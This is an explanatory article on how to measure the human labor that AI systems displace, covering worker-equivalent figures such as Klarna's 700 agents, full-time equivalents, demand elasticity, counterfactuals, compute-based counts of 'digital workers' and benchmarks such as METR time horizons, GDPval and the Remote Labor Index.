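# Measuring How Much Human Labor AI Systems Displace

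## What it means to say that AI displaces labor

Labor displacement is the loss of human work to machines. Economists have long studied it, with looms, steel mills and car factories as the standard cases. It has become a political subject again since companies began to sell AI systems that write, program and answer customers. Companies, researchers and governments now tend to describe the effect in human units: an AI system does the work of so many people, a robot replaces so many more, a data center could run millions of "digital workers". These units are easy to picture but ambiguous, because "workers" can mean work that a machine could do, work that it did, or people who no longer have a job.

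Klarna, a Swedish payments company, supplied the best-known figure of this kind in 2024, after it put an AI assistant on its customer-service chat. OpenAI, whose models power the assistant, reported in *Klarna* that it held 2.3 million conversations in its first month and did the "equivalent work of 700 full-time agents". In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said this meant Klarna needed 700 fewer agents than it usually would. He said outside suppliers employed those agents, and Klarna had not laid off any of its own employees over the chatbot.

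The figure of 700 agents is a worker-equivalent, the number of people it would take to do the machine's work. Calculating it requires knowing how much work the machine did, how long a person takes to do one unit of that work, and how many hours one worker works in the same period. Divided among 700 agents, 2.3 million conversations come to about 3,300 each, so an agent who works 160 hours a month would have to finish one about every three minutes. If a person takes six minutes per conversation, the same work would require about 1,400 agents.

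### Tasks, jobs and full-time equivalents

A task is a single piece of work, such as answering a refund request or approving a time sheet. A job is the set of tasks that one person does for one employer. This definition of a job is close to the wording in the UN Statistics Division's *Labour* (2024), a draft chapter of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring economies. Machines take over tasks, but employers hire and dismiss people for jobs, and much confusion about displacement comes from mixing up the two. Alex Imas's essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (2026) points out that if a machine can do one of a job's 20 tasks, somebody still has to do the other 19.

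In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), James Bessen followed the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared mainly because of automation. Other occupations disappeared because demand for them fell, but most survived after losing some tasks to machines.

Full-time equivalents (FTEs) express hours worked as a number of full-time workers. The UN draft defines them as total hours actually worked divided by the average hours actually worked in a full-time job. If a full-time job averages 1,700 hours a year, two people who each work 850 hours make one FTE. The length of a full-time job differs between industries and has changed over time, so the same number of FTEs can represent different amounts of work. The UN draft favors using hours worked instead and predicts that FTEs will fall out of use.

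Plain hours also have a weakness, because they count an hour from a brain surgeon the same as an hour from an unskilled worker. Worker-equivalents have the same problem. Seven hundred chat agents and 700 software engineers are the same number of workers, but their wages and output are very different, so a worker-equivalent figure is of little use without the occupation.

### Potential labor, replaced hours and net employment change

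Potential labor is the human work that machines could do if people used them fully on every task they can perform. It can be far larger than the amount of work machines have actually taken over. For example, a Brookings Institution review of research on AI and jobs notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure, the share of their tasks that AI could speed up or perform, but low on actual use of AI.

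One reason for the gap is that adoption costs money. Imas's essay describes a firm that must spend $10 million to automate a task. If it is the last task a group of workers does by hand, the firm can save all their wages. If the workers have 19 other tasks, the firm has to keep them, and the investment looks much worse.

Replaced hours are the hours of human work that machines did in place of people, minus the time people spent directing and checking the machines. Suppose a lawyer needs four hours to draft a contract. An AI system drafts it in a minute, and the lawyer then spends an hour and a half checking and fixing it. The draft is worth four hours of human work, but it replaced only two and a half hours. Some machine work replaces no hours. Klarna's assistant answers around the clock in more than 35 languages, and some of its customers would probably never have written to a human agent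 at midnight. A worker-equivalent count still includes their chats.

Net employment change is the change in the number of people employed after all adjustments, including new demand and new tasks. The lawyer's two and a half hours may not affect it, because the lawyer may take on more contracts or spend the time on parts of the job that the machine cannot do. Imas's essay describes a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which every task has to go well for the product to be worth much. A worker who splits 40 hours evenly over ten tasks spends four hours on each. Once machines do five of the tasks, the worker spends eight hours on each of the other five. If the machines do their tasks well enough, the worker becomes more valuable to the firm, even though machines have replaced half of the original hours.

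Klarna's figure of 700 comes closest to measuring replaced hours, after subtracting the time people spend running and correcting the assistant. It does not estimate potential labor, and readers cannot interpret it as a change in employment without knowing what the suppliers did with their agents.

### Displacement, the productivity effect and reinstatement

Three forces connect these quantities. Economists can write them as terms of an equation for labor demand, but the logic needs no algebra.

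Displacement is the direct effect of machines taking over tasks. Each unit of output then needs fewer human hours, so a firm with unchanged sales needs fewer people.

The productivity effect counteracts displacement by raising demand for labor. When automation lowers costs, prices fall, sales rise, and firms need more of the human work that remains. Bessen reports that labor productivity in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, yet the mills still hired rapidly because consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Customers can also spend their savings on other things, which creates jobs in industries that don't use the technology. None of this helps people in an occupation that machines have taken over completely, because machines also do the work created by extra sales.

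Reinstatement is the creation of new tasks for people. The Brookings review cites research on earlier waves of technology in which new occupations added to employment, particularly where innovations augmented workers. Such jobs may take time to appear. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) models an economy in which computing becomes 50 percent more efficient and starting a new project takes founders 25 percent less effort. The model separates hired hours on existing products from hired hours on products launched later because, according to the paper's subtitle, job losses show up before job creation. Total hired hours rise by 0.27 percent in the main version. With the income effect removed, meaning that people do not choose to work less as they grow richer, hours are 2.31 percent higher after 15 years. Under another setting they are still 0.57 percent lower. Because the effects are so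 small, their sign depends on assumptions about preferences that nobody can determine from a count of AI workers.

### A worked example

The net result of displacement and the productivity effect depends largely on demand elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. A hypothetical service employs 100 people, has no costs other than labor, and passes all savings on to its customers. A free AI system then cuts the human labor in each unit of the service by 25 percent.

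The price falls to 0.75 of its old level. With an elasticity of e, sales rise to 0.75^(−e) times their old level. Each unit takes 0.75 of the old labor, so employment becomes

100 × 0.75 × 0.75^(−e) = 100 × 0.75^(1−e).

| Demand elasticity (e) | Sales (before = 100) | People employed | Work done by AI, in worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 115 | 87 | 29 |
| 1 | 133 | 100 | 33 |
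| 1.5 | 154 | 115 | 38 |

In every row, the AI does the work of 25 people at the old sales volume, but the service may cut 25 people, cut 13, keep everyone or hire 15 more. Once sales grow, the AI's worker-equivalents are highest where the service hires the most people, so a reader who took the last column for lost jobs would rank the rows in reverse order.

Bessen's general rule is that if the price equals the wage divided by output per worker, a one percent rise in productivity changes employment by e − 1 percent, where e is the price elasticity of demand. Jobs therefore grow when e is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. His rough estimates of e for cotton are 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. In the invented service, cotton's early elasticity would turn 100 jobs into 138, and its late one would leave 75. The estimates also fell for steel, from 3.49 to 0.16, and for cars, from 6.77 to 0.15.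 Bessen's explanation is that a lower price attracts many new buyers when a product is expensive, but few once it is cheap, because most of the need for it has already been met. Demand for customer-service chat looks closer to being met already, since few people will want more refunds because answers have become cheaper to provide.

The example's assumptions favor workers. If the owners keep the saving as profit, the price does not change and 75 people remain at any elasticity of demand. If labor is only half of the cost and other costs per unit stay the same, the price falls by 12.5 percent, and the elasticity must be about 2.15 to keep employment at 100. Paying for the AI raises the required elasticity further.

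A simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) drops another assumption, that people do their old share of the extra work. In it, AI systems compete with people for jobs, including the new ones that growing firms open. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple formula gives job gains, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. At elasticities of 4 and 8, it rises by 0.7 and 0.3 points. In every case, AI ends up doing about a third of the work. An elasticity above 1 therefore doesn't guarantee job gains when AI can fill whole jobs.

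### The counterfactual

The invented service had 100 employees before the AI arrived, and nothing else about it changed. Real employers also change for other reasons, so the jobs lost or gained have to be measured against a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the technology. If a firm would have grown from 100 people to 120 but stays at 100 because of AI, then AI has eliminated 20 jobs even though nobody lost one. If another firm installs a chatbot just as it shrinks from 100 people to 80, but would have shrunk that much anyway because it was losing customers, then AI caused none of the decline.

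The second firm's managers may well credit the chatbot anyway. The Brookings review warns that a chief executive can take more pride in blaming AI for layoffs than in admitting to overhiring after the pandemic.

Researchers cannot observe what employment would have been without AI, so they estimate it, usually from workers whom AI should affect less. Using payroll records that cover millions of US workers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) estimate that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of less-exposed peers. They find no widespread displacement across the economy. How well the 19 percent figure measures AI's effect depends on the assumption that employment in both groups would otherwise have moved together.

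The comparison can also miss real losses. In the example, an elasticity of zero gives full conversion, meaning that all the time AI saves turns into lower employment. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) re-estimates comparisons of US occupations that had found no clear effect and concludes that even full conversion lies within their margin of error.

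Displacement is harder to measure when firms cut staff by not hiring. The person laid off knows about it, the layoff has a date, and the press often reports it, but when a firm leaves a post empty, the person who would have filled it never finds out. If 15 percent of staff leave each year and the firm replaces none of them, it shrinks by more than a quarter in two years without dismissing anyone. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna's staff was shrinking this way because the company had stopped hiring.

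The evidence so far points to displacement through reduced hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the gap among young workers mainly to reduced hiring. ProMarket reports that in Sweden, where employment protection makes it hard to dismiss established staff, employers with high AI exposure do not appear to be laying off many junior workers but are slow to replace those who leave. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that replacement hiring of early-career workers in exposed industries dropped abruptly when ChatGPT came out, though some of the wider trends had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic.

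A hiring slowdown also distorts the age comparisons that researchers use to detect it. *Looking for the Ladder* (Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, Economic Innovation Group, 2026) describes a hypothetical occupation in which employment of 22-to-25-year-olds falls by 25 percent in a year while employment in every other age group stays level. The drop occurs because few newcomers arrive to replace the 25-year-olds who turn 26 and leave the age band, not because employers have singled out the young. Any general cut in hiring can produce the same pattern, whether AI or high interest rates caused it.

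## Counts of digital workers estimated from computing power

Payroll records show the effect of AI only after employers have changed whom they hire. Another approach estimates potential labor as a number of "digital workers", meaning how many people's work the available AI chips could do. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described a future population of such workers as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

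Most of these counts are a fraction:

digital workers = machine output per day ÷ one person's output per day

Analysts usually measure AI output in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word. Analysts can estimate the numerator, AI output, from chips and usage statistics. The denominator, a person's output, is much harder to estimate because people do not work in tokens and nobody records how much a person thinks in a day.

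### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, calculated the fraction for OpenAI in October 2025. It estimated how many people OpenAI's hardware could match by running GPT-5, then a new OpenAI model, on the tasks that AI could already do.

Epoch AI estimated the token output in two ways, one of which starts from the chips. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and that it used about 44 percent of this capacity to run models for users and the rest for training and experiments. Epoch AI assumed that the chips running models do only 5 to 30 percent of the arithmetic they are capable of, which leaves about 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the hardware could produce very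 roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

The other method estimates daily tokens from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI assumed that customers who connect their own software to the models add another 25%, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the results of the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

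Epoch AI compares this with Google, whose models handled 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI covers tokens its models generate, while Google's total is for tokens "processed", which may include text its models only read.

Epoch AI measured human thinking at 380 words a minute, an estimate of the speed of thought, because it judged that counting only spoken or written words would miss most of it. Over eight hours that makes about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million digital workers.

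This estimate treats a token from GPT-5 as equal to a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore made a second estimate of tokens per worker, using software tasks that the evaluation organization METR has timed with human programmers. GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, eight hours of work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would cover the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

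Epoch AI combined the two approaches and published a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that interval is about 750 times the bottom. The median is close to the geometric midpoint of the METR-based range, so the thought-speed figure seems to have raised the top of the interval more than it moved the median.

An older method divides computing power by the power of a human brain, without counting tokens. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP per second, it does 8.64 × 10^19 in a day, and OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP per day would run about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and says it is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate. That is wrong by its own figures, because its median estimate of seven million is only about 60 times 116,000, or 70 times the rounded number. A 500-fold gap would need a median near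 58 million.

Part of the remaining gap arises because the brain calculation runs every brain for 24 hours a day, while the token calculations assume each person works eight. If each brain ran for only eight hours, the same hardware would support about 350,000 workers, and the gap would shrink to a factor of about 20. Both brain-based estimates fall below Epoch AI's interval. Epoch AI warns that nobody knows with much confidence how many FLOP per second a brain performs.

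| What counts as one day of human work | Amount | Digital workers on OpenAI's hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours of thought at 380 words a minute | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Eight hours of software tasks, GPT-5 using few tokens | 800,000 tokens | 24 million |
| Eight hours of software tasks, GPT-5 using many tokens | 8 million tokens | 2.4 million |
| A brain running for 8 hours | 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP | 350,000 |
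| A brain running for 24 hours | 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 116,000 |

The choice of divisor affects the estimate most. Among the token-based rows, it changes the result 33-fold, whereas the ranges for FLOP per token and chip utilization each change it about sixfold. Usage statistics provide an independent check on the hardware figures, but the divisor has no comparable check. Epoch AI adds that the right divisor differs between tasks. In translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, so a digital workforce that only translated would be larger than one that only programmed.

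### Why memory replaced arithmetic as the limit

Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve at most 30 percent of their arithmetic capacity because they have to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each token they produce. Parameters are the numbers set in training. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives an example with a model of 1.6 trillion parameters on 20 H100 chips. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition, and the chips finish these 3.2 trillion operations in about 0.05 milliseconds. Reading the parameters from memory takes about 27 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units would be idle 99.8 percent of the time.

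Operators avoid much of this by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them. But each user also takes up memory, because the chip stores intermediate results for the whole conversation so far. This store, the KV cache, is small for a short chat. An AI agent, which carries out a long task in many steps with little human direction, may build up a very long context over hundreds of turns. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) shows that when the amount of memory limits the system, the arithmetic units and the connection to memory can both be underused at the same time. It describes memory capacity as an extremely important limit for AI agents.

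Agents also reread their context at every step, which makes tokens a worse measure of their work than of a chatbot's. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) tests chips on coding-agent sessions in which more than 95 percent of the input is text whose results the system has already stored. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, while people used 1.4 trillion. At 240,000 tokens per day of human thought, the agents' tokens would equal about 30 million days. If 95 percent of them were reread text, the new text would equal only 1.5 million days.

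A footnote to Epoch AI's 2025 estimate describes the same limit. According to the footnote, memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips read from memory, usually limits how fast models generate text in long contexts, and a better method would add up a lab's total bandwidth. AI 2027, a forecast of how AI might develop, had already tried this.

### The agents that chips shipped through 2027 could run

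A year later, Epoch AI's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimated the number of agents from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need. That supply limits how many of those chips manufacturers can make. The paper took projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip, that memory could equip, and multiplied by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at the same time. It counted an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind the programming tools Claude Code and Codex.

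Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports an estimate of 33 to 171 million concurrent agents using frontier models, the most capable available. An agent that runs all 168 hours of the week does the hours of 4.2 full-time employees working about 40 hours each. Li and Bye use this ratio to estimate 140 to 700 million full-time equivalents. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

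With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper, efficient open model, Li and Bye get about 1.9 billion concurrent agents on the same hardware, equivalent in working hours to 8 billion people. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this as the upper bound. The agent count is 11 times the top of the range for frontier models and 58 times the bottom. The choice of model affects the estimate more than any other choice, but it also affects quality, so many customers would not want the cheaper model for difficult work.

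A chip can serve more agents if each one runs more slowly. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, models the trade-off between the speed of a single answer and the cost per token. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve while maintaining a required speed. NVIDIA cites speeds of 20 and 60 tokens a second per agent in reporting its results with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

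At 20 tokens a second, an agent generates 72,000 tokens an hour, more than twice the 30,000 that Epoch AI assigned to an hour of human thought. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour's worth of programming, which would take between 1.4 and 14 hours at that speed. At 60 tokens a second, it would take between half an hour and four and a half hours. Li and Bye's figure may be cautious, because they count only working hours and note that agents can work much faster than people. But that depends on the speed setting and on how many tokens a newer model needs for the same task.

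AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects a leading AI company to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI at the end of 2027, using 6 percent of its computing power, with each copy thinking 50 times as fast as a person. That could mean a workforce of 1 million if each copy counts as one worker, or 50 million if the count is adjusted for speed. The forecast puts the copies' speed at 500 words a second, which implies 10 words a second for a person. Epoch AI's figure for a person is 380 words a minute, or 6.3 a second, and at that rate the same copies would count as 79 million people.

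| Estimate | What varies | Range | Change in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Tokens in a human working day | 240,000 to 8 million | 33-fold |
| OpenAI, 2025 | FLOP per token | 100 to 600 billion | 6-fold |
| Chips through 2027 | Model that the agents use | frontier or DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11- to 58-fold |
| Chips through 2027 | Capacity for frontier agents | 33 to 171 million | 5-fold |
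| Chips through 2027 | Hours each agent works per week | 40 or 168 | 4-fold |

The difference between the estimates of 7 million digital workers for 2025 and 140 to 700 million for 2027 does not measure growth, because the estimates differ in scope and method. The 2025 figure covers one company, uses its estimated output at the time and converts tokens into human work. The 2027 figure covers projected chip supply and converts only hours.

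Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, offers a better measure of growth, an index that rates chips on their memory and the links between them as well as on FLOP per second. Epoch AI combined this index with chip sales in its *Data Insights* and estimated that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Newer chips account for much of the difference. NVIDIA says its GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as one built on the older H200, though that is the manufacturer's best-case figure.

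Seven million digital workers would become 32 million in a year if capacity grew 4.6 times, and 18 million if it grew 2.6 times. An analyst who tracked only FLOP would therefore miss almost half of the new total. Growth rates are more reliable than the counts, because an error in the divisor cancels out when the same divisor applies in both years. The error does not cancel if newer models need many more or many fewer tokens for the same work.

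Epoch AI calculates the total memory in chips from company datasheets and estimated sales, but its sales data combine the H100 and H200. The H200 has 76 percent more memory than the H100, so the assumed mix of the two noticeably affects the total.

### From capacity to work

Epoch AI writes that AI cannot fully substitute for people, so OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees, and it would be wrong to conclude that 7 million people are about to lose their jobs. People can do many tasks that AI cannot do with any amount of computing power. The estimate of 7 million digital workers covers only tasks AI can do, and computing power cannot be used to estimate how many of those tasks employers need done.

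Much of the output that Epoch AI counted was probably not work. In its usage calculation, 16 of the 20 trillion daily tokens come from ChatGPT messages. The calculation counts tokens used for a dinner recipe the same way as tokens used for debugging, even though no employer would have paid a person to provide the recipe.

The count for 2027 also assumes that every chip runs agents all the time, but chips do other work too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. The rest probably went partly to smaller developers and to models for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. Even at OpenAI, more than half of the capacity went to training and experiments, if the 2025 figures are right.

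The number of digital workers also depends on demand, which Li and Bye check by converting agents into revenue. If only 20 percent of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, their main estimate would imply revenue of $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, enough to pay for 4 to 8 percent of the computing power at current prices. Prices are falling quickly, so the same money will buy more agents, but most of the 33 to 171 million would still need new customers. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will catch up or there will be a glut. Epoch AI has likewise written that it is much easier to estimate how many tokens the world can produce than how many it will want.

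For these counts to hold, an hour of an agent's work also has to be as good as an hour of a person's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two strongest on its general index of AI capability. The models' work could still be useful if an employee corrected it, but a count based on chips leaves out the hours spent on corrections.

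Speed and quality also differ between kinds of work. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts the world's digital workforce at 6.8 million and estimates that its output of code and documents could equal that of 68 to 680 million people. It finds agents no faster than people at work that involves clicking through desktop software. On one test of such tasks, the best agent succeeded about as often as people (72.7 percent against 72.4 percent), but agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. A digital employee might therefore count as 100 people when writing code but less than one when filling in forms.

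Adding up worker-equivalents also ignores the difficulty of dividing work among many agents. A million programmers cannot finish in a minute what one finishes in two years. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that even millions of automated AI researchers could hit a ceiling, because someone or something has to divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

Most of these problems make the counts too high, but Epoch AI argues that its figure will become a lower bound on AI's economic impact. As AI takes over more of the tasks that people do, a digital worker will come closer to a general worker. AI will also do things that no person could, which a count in human units leaves out. Lower costs could also increase AI's impact, since a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging that GPT-5 could do for $1 to $10. Digital workers could also share what each learns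 on the job.

The effect of digital workers also depends on where they work. Epoch AI acknowledges that 7 million is less than 1% of the world's working population and would not be enough to drive explosive growth. But the leading AI labs employ only about 10,000 people, so 7 million digital workers doing AI research could speed it up considerably, which might in turn produce more digital workers.

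The argument that the count is a lower bound on economic impact is reasonable for a future in which AI can do most tasks, but it fails if customers leave much of the computing capacity idle. For replaced hours, the count is closer to an upper limit. If the conversion into human work is right, machines cannot replace more hours than they can supply.

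## Task tests, exposure scores and usage logs

A count of digital workers covers only the tasks that AI can do, so interpreting it requires knowing which tasks those are. Researchers grade AI systems on sample tasks, rate the tasks of whole occupations without testing AI on them, and read logs of what people ask AI to do. The tests give the best evidence of how well AI does the work, but they cover little of the economy. Ratings and logs cover nearly every occupation but give much weaker evidence of quality.

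### METR's time horizon

The best-known test result is METR's 50 percent time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced to express AI capability in human terms. It is the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

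METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can grade them. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours:

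chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

The chance of success is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50 percent horizon, and k sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1 and h is two hours, the model reaches 80 percent success only on tasks of 30 minutes or less. The model's horizon therefore depends on how much failure the reader will accept.

Horizons rose so fast in early 2026 that the test could no longer measure them well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were hard enough to tell the strongest models apart. Even after METR expanded the test in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and since May METR has warned that measurements above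 16 hours are unreliable (METR 2026).

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

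Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates. When METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake, recent horizons fell by up to 20 percent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), examines errors in the human times. If those times were all off by as much as one expert typically differs from another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, so the growth rate is again more reliable than the level.

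Even the growth rate of AI time horizons needs careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI, and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder than 2-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

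### Why a two-hour task done half the time is not two hours of labor

Suppose a firm has 100 tasks that each take an employee two hours, and an AI agent that succeeds on half of them. The employee has to check all 100 results and redo the 50 failures. If the checks catch every error and failed attempts don't shorten the redo, the average saving per task is the success rate times two hours, minus the time for one check.

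| Time to check each result | Hours saved out of 200, at 50% success | Hours saved out of 200, at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 160 |
| 20 minutes | 67 | 127 |
| 1 hour | 0 | 60 |
| 1.5 hours | −50 | 10 |

Code that comes with automatic tests belongs near the top of the table, and a legal memo near the bottom, because a reviewer may have to reread every source.

Failures tend to be concentrated in particular tasks, which can help the firm. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third, while results on the rest varied from run to run. If the firm knew which tasks were safe, it could hand those over without checks and save about 67 hours, as much as it saves by handing over everything and spending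 20 minutes on each check. It would also have to spend time finding out which tasks are safe.

An employee may also need less than two hours. METR's testers start without the background that people gain on the job, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to work that a new hire or freelancer could do in that time. If an experienced employee needs only one hour, the saving with 20-minute checks falls from 67 hours to 17.

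A horizon also doesn't measure the amount of work. METR treats 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A model with a ten-minute horizon could replace many hours of labor in a call center, while one with a ten-hour horizon would replace none at a firm that has no such tasks.

A time horizon measured on software tasks does not carry over to other work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites a METR finding that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when the model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. At 100 times shorter, a five-hour horizon becomes three minutes.

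Two AI companies have begun to publish similar internal measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the coding agents its researchers use. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents finish, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that last two to four hours. They complete 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

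Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with a projection of METR's trend to September 2026. The projected horizon at 80 percent success was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The gap is partly an artifact, because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from scores on a general capability index, not from METR measurements. Comparing the same models on both sides reduces the ratios to 33 and 41. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible, as Naam discusses. Even a 33-fold gap would matter greatly for estimates of replaced hours based on the projection.

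### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors. Professionals in those occupations based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's product with a human's, without knowing which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they rated the AI's product as good as the human's or better.

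The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 48 percent. GPT-5.2 reached about 71 percent in December 2025, and Epoch AI judged in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 probably did better. Epoch AI also noted that AI's economic effects remained muted, and attributed the gap to how benchmarks work. A test has to use clean, closed tasks if researchers are to run it quickly and repeatedly, while real work is messier.

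Even when an AI has a high win rate, checking its work may also require a lot of human labor. If its product loses 29 percent of comparisons, the employer still needs someone who can identify the inferior work. A grader's preference doesn't show whether a losing memo was slightly clumsy or contained an error that would lose a client.

Critics also dispute GDPval's choice of work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose domains by their share of GDP or from O*NET, the US database of what each occupation involves. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, where they expect frontier models to matter most. That selection suits a buyer deciding whether the newest model is worth its price, but GDPval's broad selection makes more sense for estimating how much labor AI could replace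 across the economy.

The Remote Labor Index, from the company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, comes closer to a complete job. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, including game development, 3D modeling, video production, architectural plans and data analysis. Austin County News Online reports that the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of human work worth $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would pay for them.

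When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5 percent). UNU's *Beyond the Hype* reports pass rates of 2.1 percent (five projects) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7 percent (four projects) for GPT-5. By mid-2026 the best result was still below 5 percent, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*. Many failures were basic, such as corrupt or empty files, skipped instructions and inconsistent material (Tech Brew, 2025).

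Experts accepted most of the AI output in GDPval, while clients rejected nearly all of it in the Remote Labor Index. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of work. GDPval tasks require a bounded product, often a document. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index may require a working game or a set of matching 3D files, and Scale AI's research director told Tech Brew that agents struggle with complex tools, ambiguous briefs and long tasks.

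The grading differs too. A project that the agent gets 90 percent right scores zero on the Remote Labor Index, although a freelancer might finish it from there in a fraction of the usual 25 hours. The index is a reasonable measure of how much freelance work agents can take over completely, but it leaves out most of the hours that agents save freelancers who use them.

### Epoch AI's trials on its own work

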